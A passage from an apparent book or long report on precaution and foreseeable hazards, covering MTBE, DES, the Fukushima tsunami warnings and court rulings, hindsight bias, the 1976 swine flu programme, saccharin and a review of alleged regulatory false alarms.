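Replacing lead in petrol also caused problems. Refiners chose methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which prevents engine knocking, is cheap and blends easily. Production began in Europe in 1973 and in the United States in 1979. In 1990 Congress required cleaner-burning petrol in polluted cities, and the usual concentration of MTBE in petrol sold there rose to about 11%. By 1995 MTBE was the third most produced organic chemical in the United States.

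The specialists who assessed MTBE knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. Their judgement on those subjects was defensible, although later studies questioned how much MTBE itself improved the air. But petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, some of which leak. MTBE dissolves readily in water, moves as fast as the groundwater and resists the soil microbes that break down most other components of petrol.

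MTBE also smells and tastes strongly of turpentine. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës give the figures in their chapter of the 2001 *Late Lessons* volume, *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*. Water in contact with petrol containing 10% MTBE takes up about 5,000 milligrams of it per litre. Californian officials put the lowest concentration that people can smell at 5 micrograms per litre, so one litre of the contaminated water could taint a million litres of drinking water. A Danish estimate of the threshold was 36 times higher. In Standish, Maine, the petrol from one car accident contaminated more than 20 wells.

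Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in its wells in 1995 and soon lost 71% of its local water supply. A 1998 study for the state estimated that treating contaminated water would cost $340 million to $1.48 billion a year, against air-quality benefits of $14 million to $78 million. The comparison leaves out MTBE's earlier role in replacing lead, and Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës had no doubt that it was better than lead. The oil industry replied that only 1.9% of California's public water systems contained measurable amounts. California nevertheless ordered a ban in 1999, and 15 other states had followed by 2003.

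Chemists published evidence in 1954 that ethers, the family to which MTBE belongs, hardly biodegrade, and by 1960 this was in textbooks. MTBE's taste and smell were also known. That makes MTBE a case of institutional ignorance, although Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës found no document from before 1990 in which anyone had put these facts together and warned that MTBE would persist in groundwater.

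In 1990 Erik Arvin, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, warned the Danish environmental agency that MTBE might threaten groundwater. The agency dismissed the warning because it considered leaks a minor problem and petrol components were rarely found in groundwater. The second reason was mistaken. Other petrol components were rare there partly because microbes consumed them, but MTBE resists being broken down this way.

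In *MTBE*, McGarity (2004) identified five American decisions between 1979 and 1990 that could have prevented the contamination or made it much less severe, including approving the additive, setting standards for storage tanks and requiring the cleaner petrol. McGarity's main complaint was that officials made rules for air without considering water. A University of California task force made the same criticism of the state's agencies, which dealt separately with land, air and water. A water engineer involved in the 1979 decision would probably have asked about leaks.

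### DES: a harm that took a generation to appear

Consulting more disciplines would have helped less with DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women, because its effects on a foetus fell within the field of the obstetricians who prescribed it. Doctors of the period also tended to assume that the placenta protected the foetus, as they did at Minamata. But even a doctor who carefully examined every mother and newborn would have missed the cancer DES caused, because it appeared when the daughters were in their teens or early twenties.

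In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston compared eight young women who had a rare vaginal cancer with 32 others of similar age. The mothers of seven of the eight had taken DES, and none of the other mothers had. The researchers could recognise the link from so few cases because the cancer hardly ever occurs in young women. If DES had caused a modest rise in a common cancer, the link might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

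A rule requiring 20 years of results before approval would have delayed DES, but it would also delay every useful medicine. Withdrawing DES from the women it had not helped in the 1953 trial, however, would have sacrificed no benefit, so under the *C*/*H* rule any possibility of harm was reason enough to stop, even if nobody could name the harm.

### Persistence as a warning sign

That argument does not work for CFCs, which were useful and had replaced gases that killed people. For such cases the European Environment Agency proposed looking at a chemical's general properties instead of particular harms. CFCs, MTBE and PCBs were all artificial, persistent and liable to spread through the environment. Anyone could have known from the start that if a problem developed, the chemical and the problem would take many years to go away.

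The agency found these signs by studying chemicals that had already proved harmful, so the signs would be expected to fit those chemicals. A fair test has to include other substances. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, passes largely unchanged through the body and sewage works, and researchers find it in rivers and groundwater. The iodine compounds that hospitals use to make blood vessels visible on X-rays behave in much the same way. The screen would have flagged both because they are artificial, persistent and widespread, but nobody has established that either does harm at the levels found in water. The screen would also have missed DES, which harmed people who received it directly, and arguably asbestos, which is a natural mineral.

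We don't know how many harmless substances the screen would catch, and the count would change over time. Until 1974, CFCs would have seemed an excellent example of a false alarm. But if no amount of use without observed harm can clear a persistent chemical, regulators cannot use the screen to decide when to stop worrying.

The harm done by a false alarm depends mostly on the response to it. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës left open whether persistence alone should justify restrictions or only a thorough investigation. A ban on CFCs in 1930 would have kept ammonia and sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens to prevent a harm that nobody could describe. Allowing CFCs in sealed refrigerators but not in spray cans would have had very few drawbacks and kept a great deal of chlorine out of the stratosphere.

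It is even cheaper to trace where the substance ends up and test it under the conditions there. MTBE ends up in groundwater, and a competent chemist could have done this work in the 1970s. CFCs end up in the stratosphere, whose chemistry scientists understood much less well before about 1970, so an investigation before then might have found nothing.

European law partly adopted the idea in 1979, when it made persistence one of the properties that could get a new chemical classed as dangerous to the environment. The rule covered only substances that came onto the market after September 1981. MTBE was already on sale, and its European risk assessment was still in draft at the end of 2000.

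## Fukushima: whether the tsunami was foreseeable

Engineers working for the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had worked out the danger from a tsunami three years before the disaster. Inquiries and courts have disagreed about whether that made the tsunami foreseeable.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 sent a tsunami over the station, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the local sea-level datum, and the water around them was up to 5.5 metres deep. The flood knocked out the emergency power supply, so operators could not cool the fuel, and three reactors melted down. According to Xinhua, more than 20,000 people had not been able to return home by September 2026.

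### The warnings before 2011

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method that used recorded tsunamis to calculate the highest tsunami to expect at a nuclear plant. No great tsunami earthquake had been recorded in the trench directly off Fukushima, so the method assumed that none would happen there. TEPCO used the method and prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres.

Five months later the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, disagreed in a published long-term assessment. Its seismologists counted three large tsunami earthquakes along the Japan Trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None had struck off Fukushima, but the trench's structure was broadly similar along its whole length, so they concluded that the next one could happen anywhere on it. They estimated the chance of another within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench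 and about 6% for any particular stretch.

Other officials had doubts. The Cabinet Office would have preferred to hold the assessment back, and had a caution about thin data added to the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment of June 2025, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate what such an earthquake would do at the plant. Makoto Takao, one of TEPCO's civil engineers, resisted for about 40 minutes. The agency dropped the request after TEPCO promised to cover the assessment in research on tsunami probabilities.

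In 2006, new guidelines required operators to re-check their old plants. By the end of 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers had decided they could no longer leave out the assessment, and a subsidiary did the calculation.

| Date | Basis | Wave height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| February 2008 | Rough estimate from the long-term assessment | At least 7.7 m |
| March 2008 | Full calculation from the long-term assessment | Up to 15.7 m |
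| Late 2008 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | Under 10 m, before allowing for uncertainty |
| February 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer sea-floor data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15.5 m around the main buildings |

The Jogan tsunami struck the same coast in 869. Researchers learned much more about it from 2005, partly from traces in the ground, and a 2008 paper modelled the earthquake that caused it. TEPCO used that model to calculate a tsunami height, which was below the level of the reactor buildings. Varying the assumptions, as the civil engineers' method required, would probably have added 20 to 30% to that height, but the High Court found no evidence that the executives knew this.

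The 15.7-metre estimate is close to the height of the real wave, but it applied only to the southern edge of the site. The same calculation gave a water height of 9.3 metres in front of the four reactors, which is lower than the ground there, and a flood no more than about 2.6 metres deep near the buildings.

### Who at TEPCO knew

Okuyama (2026) explains in *TEPCO and its governance* that most of what the public knows about this came out in criminal proceedings between 2017 and 2019. On 10 June 2008 the civil engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They had sketched a breakwater and a 10-metre wall on top of the 10-metre-high ground. The figure astonished everyone in the room. On 31 July Muto decided to keep the existing design height and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment, which would take about three years. Takao,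 who by then wanted countermeasures, testified that he "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded the decision as buying time.

Muto told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, in August. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, heard less. At a meeting they attended in February 2009, Masao Yoshida, who ran the department responsible for the plant's equipment, said that some people thought a wave of around 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked him what the figure was based on. Yoshida later described himself as almost an amateur on the subject.

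That summer the civil engineers proposed a team drawn from several groups to work on countermeasures. The manager of the equipment engineers asked Sakai whether it was reasonable to trouble busy manufacturers before the tsunami's height was settled. The height was unsettled because Muto had sent the question out for study. Sakai conceded the point, and the proposal failed.

On 3 March 2011 TEPCO asked government officials to soften a draft passage about repeated tsunamis on the Fukushima coast. On 7 March, four days before the disaster, it finally reported the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator.

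### What each inquiry and court required

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament published its report in July 2012. In the English summary, the commission's chairman called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". One reason, listed in the Spokesman-Review's *Key findings*, was that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since at least 2006 that a major tsunami could cut off all power at the plant. In June 2012, TEPCO had concluded that its employees could not possibly have imagined such an event. It was enough for the commission that the company and the regulator had known of a danger and had several opportunities to reduce it. The commission did not have to prove any individual's guilt or show that a particular precaution would have worked.

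In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled on residents' claims against the state without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. A lower court had held that, by the end of 2002, the responsible minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site. The Supreme Court instead considered whether an order from the minister would have prevented the accident. It reasoned that TEPCO would have built a sea wall, mainly on the south-east side, to stop the wave in its 2008 estimate, and that the real wave would also have come in from the east. One judge dissented.

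A month later the Tokyo District Court ruled for TEPCO shareholders who were suing former executives on the company's behalf. The court held that directors had to start protective work promptly if a warning was scientifically reliable, and that the 2002 assessment met this standard because leading specialists had produced it. The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022) quotes the court's view that Muto's delay showed "extreme irrationality". The court ordered four executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen.

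Both decisions in 2025 favoured the executives. On 5 March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on charges of causing deaths and injuries by negligence. Katsumata had died the previous October. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executives could have recognised a "realistic possibility" of a wave higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level. It had not shown that a wall or other works would have been ready by March 2011, so the only precaution left to consider was shutting the plant down. The court accepted that a shutdown, with its serious consequences for the electricity supply, required strong evidence of danger, and that the 2002 assessment was not strong enough.

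Newsday reported that the judges had found a tsunami "of the size that hit the plant" unforeseeable. This wording makes the defence sound easier than it was, because it would have counted against the executives if they could have foreseen any wave above 10 metres.

The Tokyo High Court was even more explicit when it overturned the shareholders' award on 6 June 2025. It held that the predicted wave needed to be only slightly higher than the ground at the plant, but the evidence for it had to be strong enough to convince everyone with an interest in the matter, including people who worried more about electricity than about an accident, that closing the plant was justified. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that nobody could ever be liable under this reasoning, since earthquakes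 are still unpredictable. The judges had partly anticipated this objection, writing that courts should demand less specific foresight from nuclear directors now that the accident has happened. The shareholders planned to appeal.

Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the acquittals in March, suggested a duty that would have been much easier to meet. He thought TEPCO should have reported the 2008 estimate to the regulator promptly instead of waiting almost three years. The regulator could then have ordered protective works. Every reactor had to stop for inspection at least once every 13 months, and under such an order it could not have restarted until the works were finished. Kusano admitted it was uncertain whether the regulator would have given the order.

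Later rulings have not changed the legal position. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total but rejected their claim against the state. In October the Tokyo District Court awarded 63 million yen to 212 residents, according to Edaily (2026), a South Korean newspaper. Under Japanese law a nuclear operator must compensate victims even if it was not at fault, so residents can win against TEPCO without proving that anyone could have foreseen the tsunami.

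### Hindsight bias

Everyone who judges these executives knows that the tsunami came. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was. To measure it, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, in a study published in 1975. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been on the evidence in the text. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group, told falsely that the Gurkhas had won, put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among readers who were not told the result.

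In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had learned the outcome to answer as if they had not. They still rated it as more probable than uninformed readers did. Kamin and Rachlinski found a similar effect on legal judgements in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). About three-quarters of the volunteers who considered a city's flood precautions in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify more. A majority of those who knew that a flood had followed judged the decision not to take more precautions negligent, and a warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

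Since trying to forget the outcome does not work, an investigator has to control the evidence instead, for example by relying only on records made before the event. That rules out some of the most damaging quotations about TEPCO, including "lost heart" and "buying time", which come from testimony in 2018. But TEPCO's papers from 2008 are damaging too. Soon after Muto's decision, his engineers wrote in a paper for other power companies that no seismological data could refute the 2002 assessment. They expected the assessment to remain hard to reject completely after the new study, and proposed carrying out whatever measures were feasible in the meantime.

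An investigator should also consider the competing warnings and opinions. The Headquarters had graded 18 earthquake forecasts by 2003, and several, including those for the Nankai and Tonankai earthquakes further south-west, had much better grades than the forecast relevant to Fukushima. In 2004 six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 40% to the view that it would happen only where one had happened before. Neither the national disaster council nor Fukushima Prefecture included such an earthquake off Fukushima in its plans. TEPCO was also busy with its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which an earthquake had shut down in 2007.

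The High Court found that nobody, including the civil engineers, had felt any urgency. The engineers had wanted to use the assessment mainly because a seismologist who would review the plant's safety check supported it. When TEPCO explained the delay to outside experts in late 2008, none of them suggested closing the plant in the meantime. So the early records support the claim that TEPCO had a credible warning it could not refute, but not that anyone thought a disaster was imminent.

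### Turner and Vaughan

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that most large accidents have an incubation period. Over months or years, facts that conflict with an organisation's beliefs about danger build up unnoticed, often because different people hold different pieces of information. This describes TEPCO's internal divisions well, since the civil engineers understood tsunamis but not what flooding would do to a reactor, while the reactor engineers knew about flooding's effects but not about tsunamis. It does not explain the July 2008 meeting, where the people who understood the wave told an executive who understood reactors about it, with staff from the other groups present.

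Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets and had come to accept it because each flight returned safely. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Okuyama also compares TEPCO with *Challenger*, but is referring to the managers who overruled their engineers the night before the launch. Vaughan's idea fits the wave estimate badly, because TEPCO had no series of near misses to get used to and its managers found the estimate shocking. The idea fits the safety check better. TEPCO had meant to submit its final report on the plant by June 2009, but by that February it expected to finish checking some reactors as late as 2012, and it kept them running in the meantime.

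### What exactly was foreseen

How this case is classified depends on which event is meant. Neither the 2002 assessment nor TEPCO's calculations included a magnitude 9 earthquake that would flood almost the whole site, so for that event the case is close to *societal ignorance*. But from June 2008 Muto had a credible warning that a wave could rise above the 10-metre ground at some point in the plant's life, and did too little about it, so that event was *foreseen and set aside*. The regulator did not have the 15.7-metre figure until four days before the disaster, so its case is one of *institutional ignorance*, although it had passed up the chance to obtain a similar figure in 2002.

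Whether the warning justified action depends as much on the precaution as on the event. The High Court assumed that TEPCO would have had to close both of its Fukushima plants, which generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the fuel prices in the judgment, replacing that electricity would have cost roughly 400 to 700 billion yen a year. With the harm set at the 13.3 trillion yen that the District Court awarded, the *C*/*H* rule would justify closure only if the annual chance of disaster exceeded about 3 to 5%. The 2002 assessment implied about 0.2% a year for an earthquake off Fukushima, and not every such earthquake would have flooded the site. The 13.3 trillion yen leaves out much of the suffering, but the harm would have to be at least 15 times greater to justify closure.

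Cheaper measures are much easier to justify. At an annual chance of 0.2%, the expected loss was about 27 billion yen a year. TEPCO's own 2004 analysis put the annual chance of a 10-metre wave at just under 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected loss about 130 million yen a year. Even that might have justified some watertight doors or batteries on higher ground. The High Court doubted that anyone at the time would have relied on watertight buildings without a sea wall, and it is uncertain whether such measures would have withstood the actual wave. But another operator, Japan Atomic Power, did not wait for the study. Between December 2008 and September 2009, partly because of the 2002 assessment, it raised an embankment and fitted flood doors and shutters at its Tokai plant, though the court considered the doors inadequate as waterproofing.

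## Swine flu, saccharin and other false alarms

Unlike TEPCO's managers, who put off acting on an uncertain warning about a tsunami, American health officials acted within weeks on an uncertain warning about influenza in 1976, but the epidemic never came.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began reporting respiratory infections. One refused to go into hospital, joined an overnight march and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases, identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the dead man. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the health secretary commissioned afterwards, reported one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 others who had caught and resisted the virus.

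Flu specialists had reasons to worry. They believed that a virus of this type had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918–19, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. New types of flu had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and many specialists expected another by 1979, though on rather thin evidence. But health officials were looking hard for more cases, and by March the only ones they had found outside Fort Dix could be traced to pigs.

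The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number. Russell Alexander of the University of Washington wanted to consider making a vaccine and storing it until there was more evidence. He put the idea so mildly that his colleagues barely remembered it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and offering it to everyone. He wrote in his memo that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (quoted in Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress voted $135 million for it.

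Vaccination did not begin until 1 October, partly because the manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. Sencer and Millar report that 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. The CDC had set up an unusually thorough system for monitoring side effects, which detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that causes weakness or paralysis. Hansen and Tickner put the rate at one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. According to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*, several hundred people developed the syndrome and more than 30 died. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

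The decision to buy the vaccine was defensible. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. By the *C*/*H* rule, spending $135 million to prevent a repeat made sense if the chance of one was above about 3.5%, near the bottom of the advisers' range. The true threshold was somewhat higher, because no vaccine would have prevented all the harm.

Injecting the vaccine was a separate decision, and the case for it was weaker. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg pointed out that only manufacturing had an urgent deadline, because producers had to order the hens' eggs in which the vaccine grew. The government could have bought the vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical officials later claimed that they could have vaccinated people within two months of such a trigger. Sencer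 had grounds to fear that flu would spread faster than that, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. By October 1976, however, eight months had passed without another outbreak. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill.

Nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would change the plan. Ford's advisers told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which was as true in August as it had been in March. Reuel Stallones, another committee member, later described the committee's reasoning as a four-cell table of whether there was a pandemic and whether there was a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as a bad outcome. That reasoning treated a false alarm as harmless, so even the smallest chance of a pandemic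 would justify vaccinating 200 million people. The Guillain-Barré cases showed that a vaccination programme could do harm when there was no pandemic.

Sencer, who lost his job in February 1977, still believed in 2006 that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. But vaccination could also kill people, and keeping the vaccine in storage would have avoided that risk.

### Saccharin

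In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin, an artificial sweetener. American law barred any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose, so the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the public protested. Congress blocked the ban and instead required a label stating that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals.

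Later research suggested that the tumours depended on the chemistry of rat urine. At very high doses, saccharin helps crystals form in the urine, and these irritate the bladder lining. This does not seem to happen in people. Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner thought the label had been reasonable, since nobody in 1977 could have known that the mechanism was specific to rats. They added that a minority of scientists still dispute that it is.

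The label's statement about laboratory animals remained true, but inferring a danger to people was a mistake. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has argued that regulators' methods routinely produce such mistakes, because they make deliberately cautious assumptions at each step from animal to human. The final estimate can therefore exceed an average person's risk by orders of magnitude. The saccharin case supports that criticism, but the label did little harm because people could still buy saccharin, which the ban would have prevented.

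### How 88 alleged false alarms became four

The European Environment Agency's editors invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution for the 2001 volume of *Late Lessons*, but no suitable ones emerged. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false positives. Most came from a few critics of regulation, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Nearly a third were on a list of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

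To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases as follows:

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
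| Real risk | 28 | Both the hazard and exposure to it exist | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked another | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk may create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not real | Saccharin |

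The other three false positives were swine flu, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and gave no new approvals until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. Corn blight is a plant disease that had destroyed much of the American crop. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case it returned. It did, but caused far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Neither flu nor blight is a technology, so the study found only two false alarms about technologies, saccharin and irradiation.

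The result depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Counting them differently changes the share of false positives:

| Treatment of the 32 undecided cases | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None is a false positive (Hansen and Tickner) | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Half are false positives | 20 of 88 | 23% |
| All are false positives | 36 of 88 | 41% |

The last figure is too high, since regulators had probably never acted on some of the 32, such as the claim that night lights cause leukaemia. But cases cannot easily leave the undecided group, because scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves noted that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They had in effect required anyone who claimed a false alarm to prove it.

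Other sources have reached conclusions on some of these 32 cases. One is the cranberry scare of 1959, when Americans feared that a weedkiller on the fruit caused cancer. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, calls it a false alarm. The 32 also include BSE and its human form, although the 2001 volume had counted BSE as a real hazard.

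The "real risk" group is also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, sometimes by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Cox thought this could explain why they found so few false positives.

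Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out the over-regulation of minor risks, a kind of false alarm they mention at the start of their chapter. They classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although a federal assessment had found most forests unharmed. The damage shows that the risk existed, but not that the regulation was proportionate. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* openly included cases in which campaigners had exaggerated a very small risk. A risk can therefore be real by Hansen and Tickner's definition and still count as a scare by the council's.

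Hansen and Tickner favour precaution. They concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and suggested that some companies complain of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. But they published their criteria and the full list of cases, and admitted that other researchers might sort them differently. Their study is good evidence that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when the evidence is against them or unsettled. It can't show how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are a sample of critics' complaints, not of precautionary measures.

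### Choosing cases by how they ended

The histories of asbestos, lead and tobacco have a similar weakness. *Late Lessons* chose hazards already known to be real, so its cases cannot show how often people gave equally credible warnings about things that turned out to be safe.

Suppose companies introduce 1,000 technologies and 100 turn out to be harmful. Suppose also that people had warned about 95 of the harmful ones and 400 of the 900 harmless ones.

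| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 400 | 495 |
| No warning | 5 | 500 | 505 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A historian of disasters sees only the "harmful" column, where 95% of cases had a warning. An official at the time has only the "warning" row to go on, and 95 of its 495 warnings, or 19%, are right. If the official ignores them all, he will be right four times out of five but will fail to act on 95 of the 100 disasters.

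The warnings in this example are still useful. The probability of harm rises from 10% to 19% when there is a warning and falls to 1% when there isn't. By the *C*/*H* rule, a 19% probability justifies any precaution that costs less than about a fifth of the harm it would prevent.

The historian's figure does not depend on the number of false warnings. If people had warned about only 45 of the harmless technologies, 95 of the 140 warnings, or 68%, would have been right, but the historian would still find that 95% of disasters had a warning.

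To get the true figures, researchers would have to list technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every chemical first sold in a particular year. They would then have to follow them all for decades and search equally hard for warnings about each. This is difficult because people usually look for old warnings after a disaster. Lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' archives, but nobody has had a reason to search a company's files for early doubts about a harmless food colouring.

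Researchers would also have to decide how to count warnings that people heeded. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as a possible false positive for future study. But programmers spent years repairing software beforehand, and if their repairs prevented serious failures, the warning was correct even though little went wrong.

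Nobody appears to have collected such data. Mazur's book comes closest. Mazur reviewed 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed in 1977 as public controversies. With about 30 more years of evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 not. Lawless made the list before many of the answers were known, so it is a fairer sample than a collection of disasters or of critics' complaints.

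The 58% applies only to warnings that became public controversies, and 31 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Lucy Deane's reports on asbestos would not have qualified because they caused no controversy. Mazur's list leaves out technologies that nobody warned about, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of harmful technologies had a warning.

Mazur did find a pattern that officials could use. Alarms were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when they did not arrive amid other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference. Resources points out that Rachel Carson's warning about DDT fails both tests, because she was a writer outside any research institution and other scares had recently been in the news. The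 fishermen of Minamata would also have failed the test of source, because they did not work at a research institution.

### What false alarms cost

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly through trial and error, and that a rule forbidding a trial until someone has shown it to be safe prevents not only errors but also discoveries that would have made people safer. This case against precaution did not depend on how many alarms proved false. Mazur thought that acting on a false warning wastes money, frightens people needlessly and damages regulators' credibility, so that the next real hazard is harder to handle.

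Hansen and Tickner replied that the two kinds of error differ in the harm they cause. A false negative such as asbestos can kill people for decades after exposure ends. Their four false positives caused mainly economic harm, apart from the swine flu deaths. They argued that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly and that it affects fewer people. They also credited the false alarms with useful results, such as a national disease surveillance system after 1976.

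The cases Hansen and Tickner accepted as false alarms were smaller in scale than the ignored hazards. The swine flu campaign cost the federal government about $100 million, and lawsuits roughly doubled that, but it killed far fewer people than asbestos. However, the claim that over-regulation is quickly caught does not fit their own cases well. The saccharin label lasted 23 years, and the pause in approving irradiated food lasted about 15. Hansen and Tickner thought the pause did little harm because better hygiene could achieve the same result. But they also cited an estimate that diseases from contaminated food cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, so hygiene was evidently not achieving that result. The swine flu campaign's surveillance system is weak evidence for precaution, since the government could have set one up without vaccinating anybody.

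Some false alarms do harm even when regulators do not act on them. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, which left more children unprotected. Large studies found no link. The case does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

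The case of nitrites shows how a regulator can take a precaution that does very little harm if the fear proves groundless. Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat but can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture let producers keep using nitrites but ordered them to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable carcinogens of this kind.

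Nuclear power could be a far more harmful false alarm than the four that Hansen and Tickner accepted. Critics of precaution say that fear of accidents stopped the United States from building reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answered that reactors also had problems with cost and radioactive waste, and that the decline began before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, mostly for financial reasons. That is a strong argument against blaming fear for the whole decline, but if exaggerated fear caused even a small part of it, the resulting air pollution and carbon emissions could easily have done more harm than a sweetener label and an unnecessary vaccination campaign.

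## What became of the 2013 warnings about emerging risks

Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and left 32 undecided, including mobile phones. The 2013 volume of *Late Lessons* gave a chapter each to mobile phones and several other disputed hazards, and these warnings are now old enough to compare with later evidence. Regulators also act on false alarms, so a ban does not show that a warning was right. Each case therefore needs separate verdicts on the evidence and the response.

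### Mobile phones and brain tumours

A phone held to the ear exposes the brain to radio waves. Unlike X-rays, these waves carry too little energy to break chemical bonds. Their only well-established effect is heating, and international exposure limits are set to prevent it. In September 2007 the European Environment Agency cautiously warned that phones might nevertheless cause brain tumours. Two years later it called the evidence stronger than before, but "still very limited, and much contested". It asked for warning labels, a review of the exposure limits and independent research, perhaps paid for by a small levy on phones. It also wanted people, especially the young, to text or use hands-free sets.

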